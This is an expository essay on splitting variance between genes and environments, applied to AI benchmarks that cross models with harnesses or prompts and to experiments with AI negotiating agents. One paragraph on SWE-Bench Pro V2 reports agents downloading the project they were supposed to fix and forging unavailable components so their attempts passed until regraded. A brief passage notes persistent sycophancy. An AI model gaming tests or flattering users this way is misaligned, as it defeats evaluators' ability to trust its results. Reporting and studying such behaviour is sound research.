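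The strongest association known at the time between a single variant and depression multiplied the odds by only 1.044. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power takes about 34,100 people, roughly a hundred times the median sample in the earlier literature. Border's results don't show that genes and stress are additive causes of depression, because thousands of variants could each interact slightly with stress, and a test of 18 genes would miss nearly all of those interactions.

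### Interaction across the whole genome

Biobanks are now large enough for researchers to estimate the combined interaction of all common variants with many environments at once. Ning and Zhou (2025), in *fastGxE*, did this for 32 physical traits in UK Biobank, using 42 environmental measures, including age, diet, exercise, sleep and smoking. Interaction accounted for 3% to 23% of the variance, depending on the trait. The average was 15%, compared with 30% for the variants' additive effects.

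Other estimates are much lower, partly because they include fewer environments. *Gene-environment interaction explains a part of missing heritability in human body mass index* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined one lifestyle factor at a time in 331,282 people. The interaction between genes and physical activity explained 0.45% of the variance in BMI.

The estimated size of an interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. *Inferring Gene-by-Environment Interactions with a Bayesian Whole-Genome Regression Model* (2020) attributes 13.7% of the variance in BMI to gene-by-environment interaction on the ordinary scale, 9.3% on a logarithmic scale, and 5.9% after the researchers reshaped the data into a bell curve. The additive share was about 27% in all three cases.

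In *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) checked how often changing a trait's scale removes an interaction. They used polygenic scores, which add up a person's variants weighted by their estimated effects, and tested whether the scores had different effects in men and women. Of 188 significant interactions across 32 traits, 23% disappeared when they took logarithms of the trait values, and 46% disappeared under some power transformation.

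Height was one of the traits whose interaction with sex disappeared when the scale changed. The interaction was significant in centimeters ($p \approx 2 \times 10^{-29}$) but not in logarithms. A variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimeters to men because men are taller. For testosterone, the interaction with sex remained significant on almost every scale tested, which makes sense because men's and women's bodies regulate the hormone differently.

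Some evidence also suggests that interactions are usually small under the conditions most people live in. *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, an article by the geneticist Sasha Gusev in The Infinitesimal, compares two methods of estimating heritability from random differences in DNA within families. One compares siblings, so it includes interactions that siblings share. The other draws most of its information from people in different families, so it largely leaves those interactions out. Both give an average heritability of about 30%, which suggests that interactions add little. Wainschtein and colleagues likewise found that an additive model fitted the resemblance among relatives very well for most traits.

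Gusev grants that the two methods covered different sets of traits, and that BMI is an exception. Sibling comparisons put the heritability of BMI at 39% to 55%, while methods that leave out interactions put it at 29% to 34%. Gusev also argues that twin studies, whose estimates average 50% to 60%, overstate heritability because they count the effects of shared environments as genetic. Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won The Missing Heritability Debate* reports that people on both sides of that dispute accept the new genome results but disagree about what they mean.

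Gene-environment interactions that are small in one sample may be larger in another. UK Biobank, for example, recruited volunteers aged 40 to 69 in one wealthy country. *Analyzing complex traits and diseases using GxE PRS* (2025) reports that interaction shares were "generally quite modest" and warns that they could be considerably higher in more extreme environments.

### Additive variance without additive genes

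Huang and Mackay (2016) argue in *The Genetic Architecture of Quantitative Traits Cannot Be Inferred from Variance Component Analysis* that a small interaction variance does not show that genes act additively. They focus on interactions among genes, but their reasoning applies to any pair of causes.

When a variant is completely dominant, one copy has the full effect and a second copy adds nothing. This is as far from additive as one gene can be without reversing its effect. If 10% of all copies of the gene in a population are this variant, 81% of people have no copy of the variant, 18% have one and 1% have two. Geneticists calculate the additive variance by fitting the best straight line through the three groups, and they call the remaining genetic variance the dominance variance. Only 1% of people have two copies, so the line fits most of the population closely and the additive variance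 is 95% of the genetic variance. If half of all copies are the variant, the additive share is 67%, even though the gene works the same way.

The additive part is large because the method fits it first and leaves only the remainder for interaction. Huang and Mackay reversed the order. They coded the variants as if one version always dominated the other, fitted that pattern first, and left the remainder for additive effects. In simulations where every gene really was additive, the dominance coding still captured most of the genetic variance. They then applied such codings to real data on human height, treating the rarer version of every variant as recessive, or pairing variants at random as if they interacted. Both codings explained a substantial part of the variance, with larger estimates than the ordinary additive model gave. A large additive share therefore doesn't prove that interaction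 is unimportant, since the same reasoning applied to these results would prove that additive effects are unimportant.

Additive variance is still useful for predicting the effects of selection, as Lewontin acknowledged, but finding out how genes work takes a different kind of evidence. *Pervasive context-dependent effects in the genetic architecture of complex and quantitative traits* (2026) describes an experiment on yeast, whose growth researchers can measure repeatedly in controlled conditions. In each of ten conditions, genetic differences explained 95% to 99% of the variance in growth, but additive effects explained only 38% to 76%.

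### When genotypes and environments go together

Human genotypes are spread unevenly over environments, unlike the genotypes in a crossed experiment. Parents pass on genes and also provide the home, people with similar ancestry tend to live near each other, and people choose surroundings that suit them. The resulting extra variance is the gene–environment **covariance** term, $2\,\mathrm{Cov}(G,E)$, in the formula that Lynch and Bourrat use.

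Even without interaction, covariance between genes and environment prevents a unique division of the variance between them. Suppose a child's vocabulary score is the sum of a genetic part and an environmental part. Each part has a variance of 100, and the covariance between them is 50, because children with a higher genetic part tend to live in homes with more books. The total variance is 100 + 100 + 2 × 50 = 300. The variance of the genetic part is 33% of this total, but the genetic part alone would predict 75% of the variance in scores, because it also carries information about the home. The same two figures apply to the environment. Studying more children would not narrow the gap between 33% and 75%, since both figures correctly describe the same population.

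Adjusting for where people came from changes heritability estimates more for some traits than for others. Wainschtein and colleagues' unadjusted estimates for education and a test of reasoning were 48% to 61%. Gusev reports that these fell to 40% to 43% with adjustment for genetic ancestry, then to 38% to 40% with adjustment for broad geography, and to 32% to 34% with adjustment for finer geography. The same adjustments made almost no difference to the estimates for height. Gusev says nobody knows whether the last adjustment removes too little of the environment's influence or too much.

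Comparing siblings avoids much of the difficulty, because each child gets a random half of each parent's genes. *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations* (2025) explains that ordinary genome-wide estimates can include the effects of relatives' genes, which shape the home a child grows up in, and that within-family estimates remove these effects. Gusev cites a comparison of about 80,000 sibling pairs that put the heritability of years of education at 7.6%, with a standard error of 9.5 percentage points. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 26%, while Wainschtein and colleagues' estimate from unrelated people was 35%.

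Covariance also complicates the search for interaction. Trzaskowski, Harlaar and colleagues (2014), in *Genetic influence on family socioeconomic status and children's intelligence*, used the DNA of 3,000 unrelated children to show that family socioeconomic status is itself partly genetic. Rich and poor families therefore differ in their genes as well as their circumstances. Unlike Cooper and Zubek's rat experiment, a study that finds different heritabilities in the two groups has not observed the same genotypes in two environments. Biobank measures of diet, exercise and smoking have the same weakness, because people's genes influence these behaviours. An apparent interaction between a gene and smoking may partly be an interaction between that gene and the genes that make people more likely to smoke.

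## Experiments that pair several models with several prompts or harnesses

Unlike geneticists who study people, anyone with access to a trained model can run the same copy under as many instructions as they like. Because the weights stay the same, researchers can measure the model's norm of reaction directly, as botanists did by planting pieces of one plant in three gardens. They can also repeat a run without changing anything. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, so these reruns give different results, and the differences show how much variation comes from chance.

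Public rankings of AI agents seldom test every model in the same harnesses. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, point out that entrants to a leaderboard choose their own harnesses, so a model's rank may partly reflect its harness. Adding more benchmarks doesn't fix this if each one comes with its own harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that when a harness appears on only one benchmark, nobody can separate its effect from how well it happens to suit that benchmark. Separating the two requires the same models and harnesses to appear together on more than one benchmark, and few do in existing data. Researchers avoid the problem by running every model in every harness, or with every prompt.

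### Five models in five harnesses

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models in five harnesses, including Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI. Each model attempted 107 medical tasks, divided into four groups, three times in each harness, for a total of 8,025 runs. The time limit and each model's server settings stayed the same, so a model's runs on the same task in different harnesses differed only in the harness.

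For each group of tasks, they took the average score of model $m$ in harness $h$ on run $\sigma$ and wrote it as

$$\bar{y}_{mh\sigma} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon_{mh\sigma}.$$

This is the equation that Lewontin criticized, with models in place of genotypes and harnesses in place of environments. Besides the overall mean $\mu$, it has a term for the model ($\alpha_m$), one for the harness ($\beta_h$), one for their interaction ($\gamma_{mh}$) and one for how far a run departs from its pair's average ($\varepsilon_{mh\sigma}$). If we square each term and add it up over all the runs, the total splits into four parts,

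$$SS_T = SS_M + SS_H + SS_{MH} + SS_E,$$

and dividing each part by the total gives its variance share.

| Tasks | Model | Harness | Interaction | Reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical calculations | 73.2% | 5.3% | 9.5% | 12.0% |
| Finding a fact in a long patient history | 47.4% | 25.4% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Clinical data workflows | 36.4% | 9.6% | 14.1% | 39.8% |
| Hospital and insurance websites | 73.2% | 9.5% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
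| **Average** | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | 18.2% |

In their summary, Wang and colleagues add the harness and interaction columns and report the total, about a quarter of the variance. The total is correct, but it assigns the whole interaction to the harness. If the interaction were assigned to the model instead, the model's share of the variance would be 69%.

Part of the interaction column is also due to chance, as it was in the maize trial. Each pair's average comes from only three runs, so the pairs would depart a little from additivity even if the effects of models and harnesses were exactly additive. The 25 pairs leave 16 independent comparisons for the interaction and 50 for the reruns, so chance should produce an apparent interaction about 16/50 as large as the rerun share. That averages 5.8%, half of the interaction in the table. For the data workflows, where even the best pair solved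 only 10% of the tasks, it is 12.7%, nearly all of the measured 14.1%.

Most of the interaction on the website tasks is real, since chance would produce only 2.6 of the 9.4 percentage points. Moving from Codex to Claude Code raised GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 0% to 26%, but Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's only from 42% to 47%.

### Twelve models with ten prompts

In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt instead of the harness. They asked 12 models to think of things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts: a plain request, five with a strategy, such as giving the model a creative persona, and four with small changes, such as spelling mistakes. Each model answered each prompt 100 times. A scoring program rated how original the ideas were, and the researchers counted the ideas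 in each answer, a measure psychologists call fluency.

In the paper's summary, model choice accounts for 40.9% of the variance in originality, prompts for 36.4% and reruns for 10.6%. The remaining 12.1% is the interaction between model and prompt, which is larger than the rerun share but appears only later in the paper. For fluency, the summary gives 51.3% for the model, 4.2% for the prompt and 33.7% for reruns. The remaining 10.8% must also be the interaction, because the statistical model has only four parts.

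None of the ten strategies was about the number of ideas, so the prompts barely varied in that respect. The results therefore don't show that prompts have little influence on how many ideas a model produces. A request for exactly five ideas might well have more effect than any change of model.

### Why the shares disagree

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) reported much smaller shares in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a test of whether agents can fix and extend real software. In a side study, they ran three models in three harnesses once on each of the 642 tasks and recorded whether each attempt passed. The harness accounted for 0.3% of the variance and the model for 2.7%.

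| Study and outcome | Model | Harness or prompt | Interaction | Task | Reruns and remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, average score | 57.5% | 12.4% | 11.9% | averaged out | 18.2% |
| Haase and colleagues, originality | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12.1% | only one task | 10.6% |
| Haase and colleagues, fluency | 51.3% | 4.2% | 10.8% | only one task | 33.7% |
| Dan and colleagues, pass or fail | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 31.7% | 65.0% |

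Most of the gap between the top and bottom rows comes from what each study counted as a case. Wang and colleagues averaged over tasks before they split the variance, which removed the differences between easy and hard tasks. Dan and colleagues kept every attempt separate, so their variance includes the difference between tasks that nearly every agent solves and tasks that most agents fail. It also includes a remainder of 65%, which combines chance with how well particular tasks suit particular models or harnesses, and these can't be separated with only one attempt per task.

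Among the nine pairs in the bottom row, the model accounts for 80% of the differences, the harness for 9% and the interaction for 11%. The same calculation for the medical tasks gives 70%, 15% and 15%. Calculated this way, the harness share is less than twice as large in one study as in the other, rather than about forty times as large.

A tiny share can also hide a difference that matters. For two of the three models, pass rates varied by no more than 1.7 points across harnesses. The third, Inkling, passed 91.6% of the tasks in OpenCode but 84.1% in Pi, so it failed almost twice as often in Pi. Anyone choosing a harness for Inkling would want to know that, and couldn't infer it from the 0.3% share.

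The shares also depend on which models the researchers included, since they describe only the population sampled. Wang and colleagues compare how much scores vary when only the harness changes with how much they vary when only the model changes. The ratio of the two variances is

$$\frac{\overline{HV}}{\overline{MV}} = \frac{SS_H + SS_{MH}}{SS_M + SS_{MH}},$$

so it is above one only if the harness has a larger main effect than the model. For finding facts in patient histories the ratio is 0.64, but if we leave out two of the five models it rises to 1.45. On a set of programming tasks, *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports a ratio of 7.8. That experiment used three leading models that scored within 5 points of one another in any one harness, so there was little variation for the model to account for. A weak fourth model would have lowered the ratio without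 changing any harness.

The choice of prompts matters just as much. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used four wordings of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and attributed only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score to the prompt and its interactions. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) found that changes that keep a question's meaning can account for up to half of the variance in whether one model answers correctly. These changes included typos, split words and strings of extra characters, which disturb models more than careful rewording does. The researchers also analyzed each model separately, so the total variance did not include differences between models. They ran each version only once, so some of the variation they attribute to prompts is rerun variation,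 and they call their figure an upper limit.

Messing's work on safety ratings shows how an average can hide the influence of prompts. Three models judged whether other models' answers were safe, following differently worded instructions. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance, the wording alone for less than 0.5%, and the interaction between the two for 12.4%. The wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient, so its effects largely canceled in the average over judges.

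One experiment can also give opposite impressions depending on which outcome is measured. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 programming tasks. For a given model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and most of those differences were indistinguishable from zero. But the OpenCode harness used about 40 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task as the Goose harness. The harness therefore seems to matter far more than the model to someone who cares about the bill, but not to someone who cares only about working code.

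Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, asked seven models to score 1,946 transcripts of companies' calls with investors, using identical prompts. On average, differences between transcripts accounted for 34% of the variance, differences between models for 33%, and the rest for 32%. The transcripts' share was 74% when the models rated how positive a text was, but only 4% when they counted specific details such as names and dates, even though the prompt spelled out exactly what to count.

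The answer also depends on the scale of measurement. In Vats and Golev's experiment, switching from Goose to OpenCode multiplied token use by 40.8 with one model and 41.9 with the other, so there is almost no interaction when the effect is measured as a ratio. The interaction is large when the effect is measured in tokens, because the same switch added 1.1 million tokens per solved task with one model and 1.5 million with the other. Messing's figure of 2.7% for prompts on MMLU rises to 6.1% after a logit transformation, which uses the logarithm of the odds.

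### Does the effect of a harness depend on the model?

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested directly for interaction, on questions that require an assistant to use tools. It predicted that weaker models would gain more from a harness that gives the agent more structure. The interaction was highly significant, but in the opposite direction. Claude Opus, the most capable of the Anthropic models tested, gained the most. Two structured harnesses multiplied its odds of a correct answer by 3.3 and 3.6, and most of the other models gained less.

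*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compares two versions of one harness. The plain version shows the model the full history and stops when the text no longer fits in the model's context window, the amount it can read at once. The other version shortens old tool results as the window fills and prompts the model to try something else when it repeats a failing command. Lewis ran four models with both versions on the same 169 programming tasks, using a very small window, and measured the share of broken tests each model repaired.

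| Model | Plain version | Managed version | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 28% | 49% | 21 | 1.8 |
| Devstral | 17% | 37% | 20 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.8 | 20% | 35% | 15 | 1.7 |
| Nemotron | 12% | 18% | 6 | 1.5 |

All four models improved, but the largest gain is more than three times the smallest. The models differ much less when the gains are expressed as ratios. The gain also depends on the size of the context window. When Qwen3.6 had a window almost 13 times as large, the managed version made no detectable difference on these tasks (−0.3 points, 95% interval −4.5 to 3.9). Lewis ran each version once per task, so the comparison does not measure how much scores vary between runs.

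Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) on programming tasks, and repeated many of the runs. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness changed the result of 13% of tasks in a typical comparison, from pass to fail or the reverse. Rerunning the same model in the same harness also changed 13%, while switching model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they compared Claude Code, which sends the most text with every step, with mini-SWE-agent, which sends the least. Averaged over four models, the two differed by 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average gap of more than about 1 point.

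They nevertheless found that the effect of OpenCode depends on the model. With Qwen3.8-27B, it scored 9 points lower than mini-SWE-agent on the 445 tasks. Liu and Han trace most of this loss to long answers. When a reply reaches the maximum length, Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode ends the attempt. OpenCode ended 34 attempts this way, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored slightly higher than mini-SWE-agent on the 445 tasks, by a margin that could be chance, and 14 points higher on the 45 hardest. Each of these comparisons used two runs. So the norms of reaction probably cross, and if they do, no change of scale would remove the interaction.

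Without reruns, it is easy to see crossings that aren't there. In the first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the 445 tasks, the three harnesses finished within 0.2 points of one another. In the second, mini-SWE-agent finished 3.4 points behind OpenCode, a statistically significant gap within that run. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant, so somebody who had made only the second run would have reported a harness effect that the combined data don't establish.

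*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* makes the most dramatic claim of interaction. It tests whether two models swap places when the harness changes, and counts six reversals in nine comparisons. With three harnesses, at least two must rank a given pair of models the same way, so each pair can swap places in at most two of its three comparisons. Six reversals is therefore the maximum, and every pair of models changed order somewhere. But the models were within 5 points of one another, and Liu and Han calculate that a single run on 445 tasks can reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more, so chance could have produced some of the reversals.

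The effects of harness components can also be nearly additive. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports a test of all 32 combinations of five optional harness components, with one small model answering questions. A formula that gave each component a fixed effect explained 91.6% of the variation among the 32 averages. Adding a term for every pair of components raised this only to 93.7% and made the formula worse at predicting combinations left out of the fit. This is good evidence that the pairwise interactions were small for this model and task, but the experiment doesn't show whether the components would have the same effects in a different model, since it included only one.

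### Personality and flattery

These experiments all scored how well a model performed. Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026), in *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, studied how a model comes across. They told one model, GPT-5.2, to have a certain personality trait, gave it a role (chat partner, salesperson or customer), and sometimes told it to be emotional or rational. Another model then read the conversations and rated the personality it perceived. The researchers reported $\omega^2$, an effect size that estimates each factor's share of the variance.

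| Trait | Told to have the trait | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.254 | 0.424 | 0.122 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.134 | 0.171 | 0.200 |
| Extraversion | 0.291 | 0.245 | 0.000 |

Within one model, the effects of the instruction and the role are additive for extraversion, as far as we can tell from the experiment, but far from additive for conscientiousness. There, the interaction is larger than either main effect, so the effect of telling the model to be conscientious depends heavily on whether it is chatting or selling. One plausible reason is that salespeople and customers already came across as more conscientious than chat partners without being told to, leaving the instruction less to add. For neuroticism, the instruction accounted for 93% of the variance and the role hardly mattered.

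Nagao and colleagues used only one generating model, so they could not see whether other models would respond in the same way. *SyPS* (2026) compares several models on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. It plots each model's sycophancy under a series of prompts, some seeking approval and some asking for frankness, which is effectively a norm of reaction. Some models have nearly flat profiles and others change a great deal. A flat profile isn't necessarily good, because on one set of questions many models were highly sycophantic under almost every prompt. Prompts would explain only a small share of the variance there, and an operator might take that as a sign that the models were reliable, when the prompts had mostly failed to reduce their sycophancy.

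### Ready-made models and successful tasks

None of these experiments isolates developer training as a cause, because the researchers used ready-made models, which differ in many ways at once. Haase and colleagues add that their "model" factor includes each provider's default settings. The 58% and 41% of variance attributed to the model therefore cover all of these differences together, and don't show what would happen if a developer changed one part of the training.

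Harnesses are bundles too, but researchers can take them apart fairly easily. Wang and colleagues built their own harness and switched off one part at a time. Removing the planning tool cut GPT-OSS-120B's success on the website tasks by 18 points but left Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's unchanged. Doing the same with a model is much more expensive because every variant needs its own training run.

Most of the outcomes are also unsuited to questions about responsibility. In a benchmark, the developer, the operator and the user all want a correct answer, so you can't tell from a high score whose wishes the agent would follow if they conflicted, or even whether it did what it was asked. When Dan and colleagues left the internet open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts and downloaded the project it was supposed to be fixing in 25 of them. After they closed the connection, some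 agents forged software components they couldn't download, and those attempts passed until the researchers graded them again on a clean machine. A pass rate would also have counted an agent that refused to take part as a failure. The researchers wrote all the prompts themselves, so the range of instructions in these tables may look nothing like the range people actually give.

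## Experiments with people who instruct AI agents

In two other experiments, people with something to gain instructed AI agents that then bargained on their behalf. The results seem to contradict each other. In one, outcomes depended heavily on who had written the instructions, and better models made little difference. In the other, the better model got better prices, while telling an agent to bargain hard had no detectable effect.

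### One car and many sets of instructions

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra asked people to write instructions for AI agents that would buy and sell a used 2020 Toyota Camry. Each person wrote one set for a buyer and one for a seller, and the agents bargained with other participants' agents over several rounds. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the agents were dividing a surplus of $4,000. If they failed to agree, neither side got any of it. Participants earned a bonus of a thousandth of their average surplus, about $2 for someone who got half in both roles. They could run as many practice negotiations as they liked before submitting their instructions.

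Because everyone had the same goal, different tastes should not have led to different results. If the instructions didn't matter, only randomness in the model's output would make people's results differ. Imas's slides report that measured characteristics of the people who wrote the prompts explained about 17% of the variation. The text of the prompts, represented as embeddings (lists of numbers that encode meaning), explained 63%. The slides describe the effect of better models as "not much of a difference".

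The 17% and the 63% overlap. The agents had no information about the people instructing them except the prompt, so a person's gender or personality could affect the result only by changing the text. Bronevetsky (2026), in notes on a talk by Imas that are also titled *Agentic Interactions*, treats the 63% as unmeasured variation among people. But the notes also give 73% as the total share associated with individuals, which is less than the 80% that the two shares would add up to if they were separate.

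The rules of this game let instructions affect the outcome a lot. According to Bronevetsky, the examples of bad prompts set strict limits, such as a maximum price, while the good ones described a strategy. If a buyer's agent can't go above $19,500 and a seller's can't go below $20,500, they can't make a deal, even though any price between $18,000 and $22,000 would leave both people better off. Imas's slides show that many outcomes clustered at an even split and at zero, which is what both sides get when they don't agree.

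Imas and colleagues also had people negotiate over the same car directly. Their results varied about as much as the agents' did, or somewhat less, so using agents did not make outcomes more uniform. Gender gaps appeared in both versions but in opposite directions.

### Real goods and two models

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Anthropic used the answers to write a system prompt for each person's agent and gave everyone $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings and negotiated on the company's chat platform without consulting the people they represented.

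Anthropic ran four copies of this market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. The agents there made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

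Since the same items were for sale in every market, Anthropic could estimate how the model affected an item's price. On average, Opus sold an item for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought one for $2.45 less. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each.

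Some participants wanted a friendly agent because they would be dealing with colleagues, and others wanted one that would "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and mark which people had asked for aggressive bargaining. Those people's agents were not significantly more likely to sell an item, and did not pay significantly less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more, but nearly all of that gap disappeared after Anthropic adjusted for the higher prices these sellers had asked for in their interviews. Anthropic concluded that model quality "mattered much more", and noted that this was in some tension with the results of Imas and colleagues.

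### What each design varied

| | *Agentic Interactions* | Project Deal |
|---|---|---|
| **People's goals** | The same for everyone | Whatever each person wanted |
| **Author of the prompt** | The participant, after practice | Anthropic, from a short interview |
| **Goods** | One car, with $4,000 to divide | Over 500 listed items, median price $12 |
| **Measure of the instructions** | The whole text | Whether the person asked for aggression |
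| **Measure of influence** | Share of variance | Difference in dollars |

The last row accounts for some of the disagreement. We can convert Project Deal's dollar differences into shares of variance to see what result it would have reported that way. If half of the agents use each model, the seller's model adds a variance of $0.25 \times 2.68^2 \approx 1.8$ to prices (in squared dollars), and the buyer's model adds $0.25 \times 2.45^2 \approx 1.5$. Anthropic doesn't give the total variance, but a standard deviation is always at least as large as the gap between the mean and the median. The mean price was $20.05 and the median was $12, so the standard deviation was at least $8.05 and the variance at least 65. The models therefore account for at most about 5% of the variance in prices.

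Anthropic could have correctly reported that the choice of model explains very little of the variation in prices, because a snowboard costs more than a bag of ping-pong balls whichever model sells it. Imas and colleagues used a single car, so differences between goods added nothing to the total variation, and people and prompts accounted for larger shares of it.

The effect of a better model also depends on whether the other side gets it. In Anthropic's estimates, switching the seller from Haiku to Opus raises the price by $2.68 and switching the buyer lowers it by $2.45, so switching both raises it by only $0.23. If Imas and colleagues upgraded buyers and sellers together, we would expect average prices to change very little, even if the better model has an advantage over a weaker one. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which sellers with weaker agents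 made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents.

Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap is more than twice the average effect of the buyer's model, so the effects of the seller's and buyer's models may interact. But the two averages cover different items, and Anthropic's main estimate assumes that the buyer's model has the same effect whichever model is selling.

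The designs also treated people's instructions differently. Imas and colleagues gave each agent a participant's own prompt and analyzed all of the text. In Project Deal, everyone answered the same interview questions, and the analysis of bargaining style reduced their wishes to a yes or a no. To estimate how many extra deals Opus made, Anthropic compared each person's results with Opus to their results with Haiku. This isolates the model's effect well, but it removes the effect of everything constant about the person, including the instructions, whose variation Imas and colleagues set out to measure.

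### What the missing effect of aggression shows

Aggressive instructions had no significant effect, but as with the mouse experiments, the margin of error shows how large an effect the data still allow. We can calculate that margin from an estimate and its P value if we assume that chance errors follow a bell curve. The next table gives Anthropic's estimates, with the 95% intervals calculated this way in brackets.

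| Outcome | Opus instead of Haiku | Aggressive instead of other instructions |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance that an item sells** | +6.6 points (−0.2 to 13.5) | +5.2 points (−7.7 to 18.1) |
| **Price the seller gets** | +$2.68 (0.26 to 5.10) | +$0.95 (−0.76 to 2.66), allowing for asking price |
| **Price the buyer pays** | −$2.45 (−4.42 to −0.48) | +$0.56 (−3.33 to 4.45) |

In the first row, the two effects are almost the same size and neither is significant. In the last, aggressive instructions could have saved buyers as much as $3.33 per item, which is more than the estimated saving from Opus. The data are also compatible with aggression costing buyers money. The evidence that the model affected prices is good, but the evidence that aggressive instructions had no effect is weak. (The middle figure for aggression needs extra caution. Anthropic's footnote defines that outcome as a fraction of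 the gap between the asking price and the minimum price, but gives the estimate in dollars.)

The intervals for aggression are wider in the first and last rows because Anthropic assigned only the model at random. It could compare how both models sold the same person's items, but each person gave only one set of instructions, so it had to compare people who gave aggressive instructions with people who didn't. With 69 participants, that comparison is imprecise. The estimate also averages over both models, and three quarters of the agents ran on Opus, so it would understate the effect of aggressive instructions on Haiku if Opus ignored them.

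One part of what users said, the asking price, did correlate with the outcome. Aggressive sellers named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews, and their items sold for about $6 more. An asking price is also an instruction, and it may matter more than a request to be tough. Anthropic adjusted for it to isolate the effect of bargaining style, but an estimate of the total influence of the seller's instructions should include its effect. But people may ask more for better items, and nobody assigned asking prices at random, so we can't say how much of the $6 they caused.

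The model can also influence the opening price. Opus listed one participant's lab-grown ruby at $60, while Haiku listed it at $40. Buyers bid Opus's price up to $65 and talked Haiku's down to $35.

The sample was also too small to show clearly whether people noticed the disadvantage of having the weaker model. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice, but the true share who would prefer the Opus results could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 79%.

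Anthropic later ran a larger and more controlled version, *Project Swap* (2026), in which employees in six offices traded books through their agents. The company reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again found that the model affected negotiating outcomes more than the instructions did. The repetition removes much of the uncertainty due to chance. But the researchers supplied the instructions for these reruns, so the comparison depends on how much they chose to vary them.

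### Instructions that win deals and lose money

An instruction can also have two effects that work against each other. In early 2025, MIT researchers held a competition in which people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that the competition involved more than 180,000 negotiations and participants from more than 40 countries. Every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, the terms of a rental contract and the terms of a job.

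Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, had a language model score each prompt from 0 to 100 for how much it emphasized warmth. Agents with warmer prompts reached agreement more often than colder agents, but on worse terms. In the rental and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on several issues, warm agents still earned more points overall because fewer of their negotiations failed. Walsh writes that aggressive agents sometimes got good terms but more often ended up with no deal.

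The prices in Project Deal need careful interpretation because they exist only for items that sold. An aggressive agent could get a good price on every sale and still leave its owner with unsold goods. Adding up each person's results would count both effects, but it might show no difference because they cancel.

Every agent in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the results show that instructions can matter a great deal within a single model. Vaccaro and colleagues chose this model partly because it followed prompts more faithfully in pilot tests than the other OpenAI models and settings they tried. If models differ in how closely they follow instructions, this choice makes instructions look more influential than they would be on an average model. The competition can't show how much more, because it used only one model.

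The prompts were not random either, so people who wrote warm prompts may also have written more careful ones. Vaccaro and colleagues left out the interaction between warmth and dominance because negotiation theory emphasizes their separate effects. Their estimates therefore don't show whether warmth helps a dominant agent more than a less dominant one, although the competition presumably included both.

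### Users who stay in the conversation

In all of these experiments, people gave their instructions and then left. Real users often check in, answer questions and approve decisions. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two arrangements in 11,200 runs across seven negotiation games and eight models. When the user was absent, the agent got a written description of what the user wanted. When the user was present, the agent had to ask for that information in a private chat, could consult the user during the negotiation, and needed the user's consent to a deal. Another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, played the user, so the results don't show how much real people differ.

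Having a user raised the agent's payout by 13.7% on average, but the effect depended on the model and the game.

| Change in payout with a user | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Selling one good** | +43.5% | +25.6% |
| **Service contract** | +37.9% | −22.9% |
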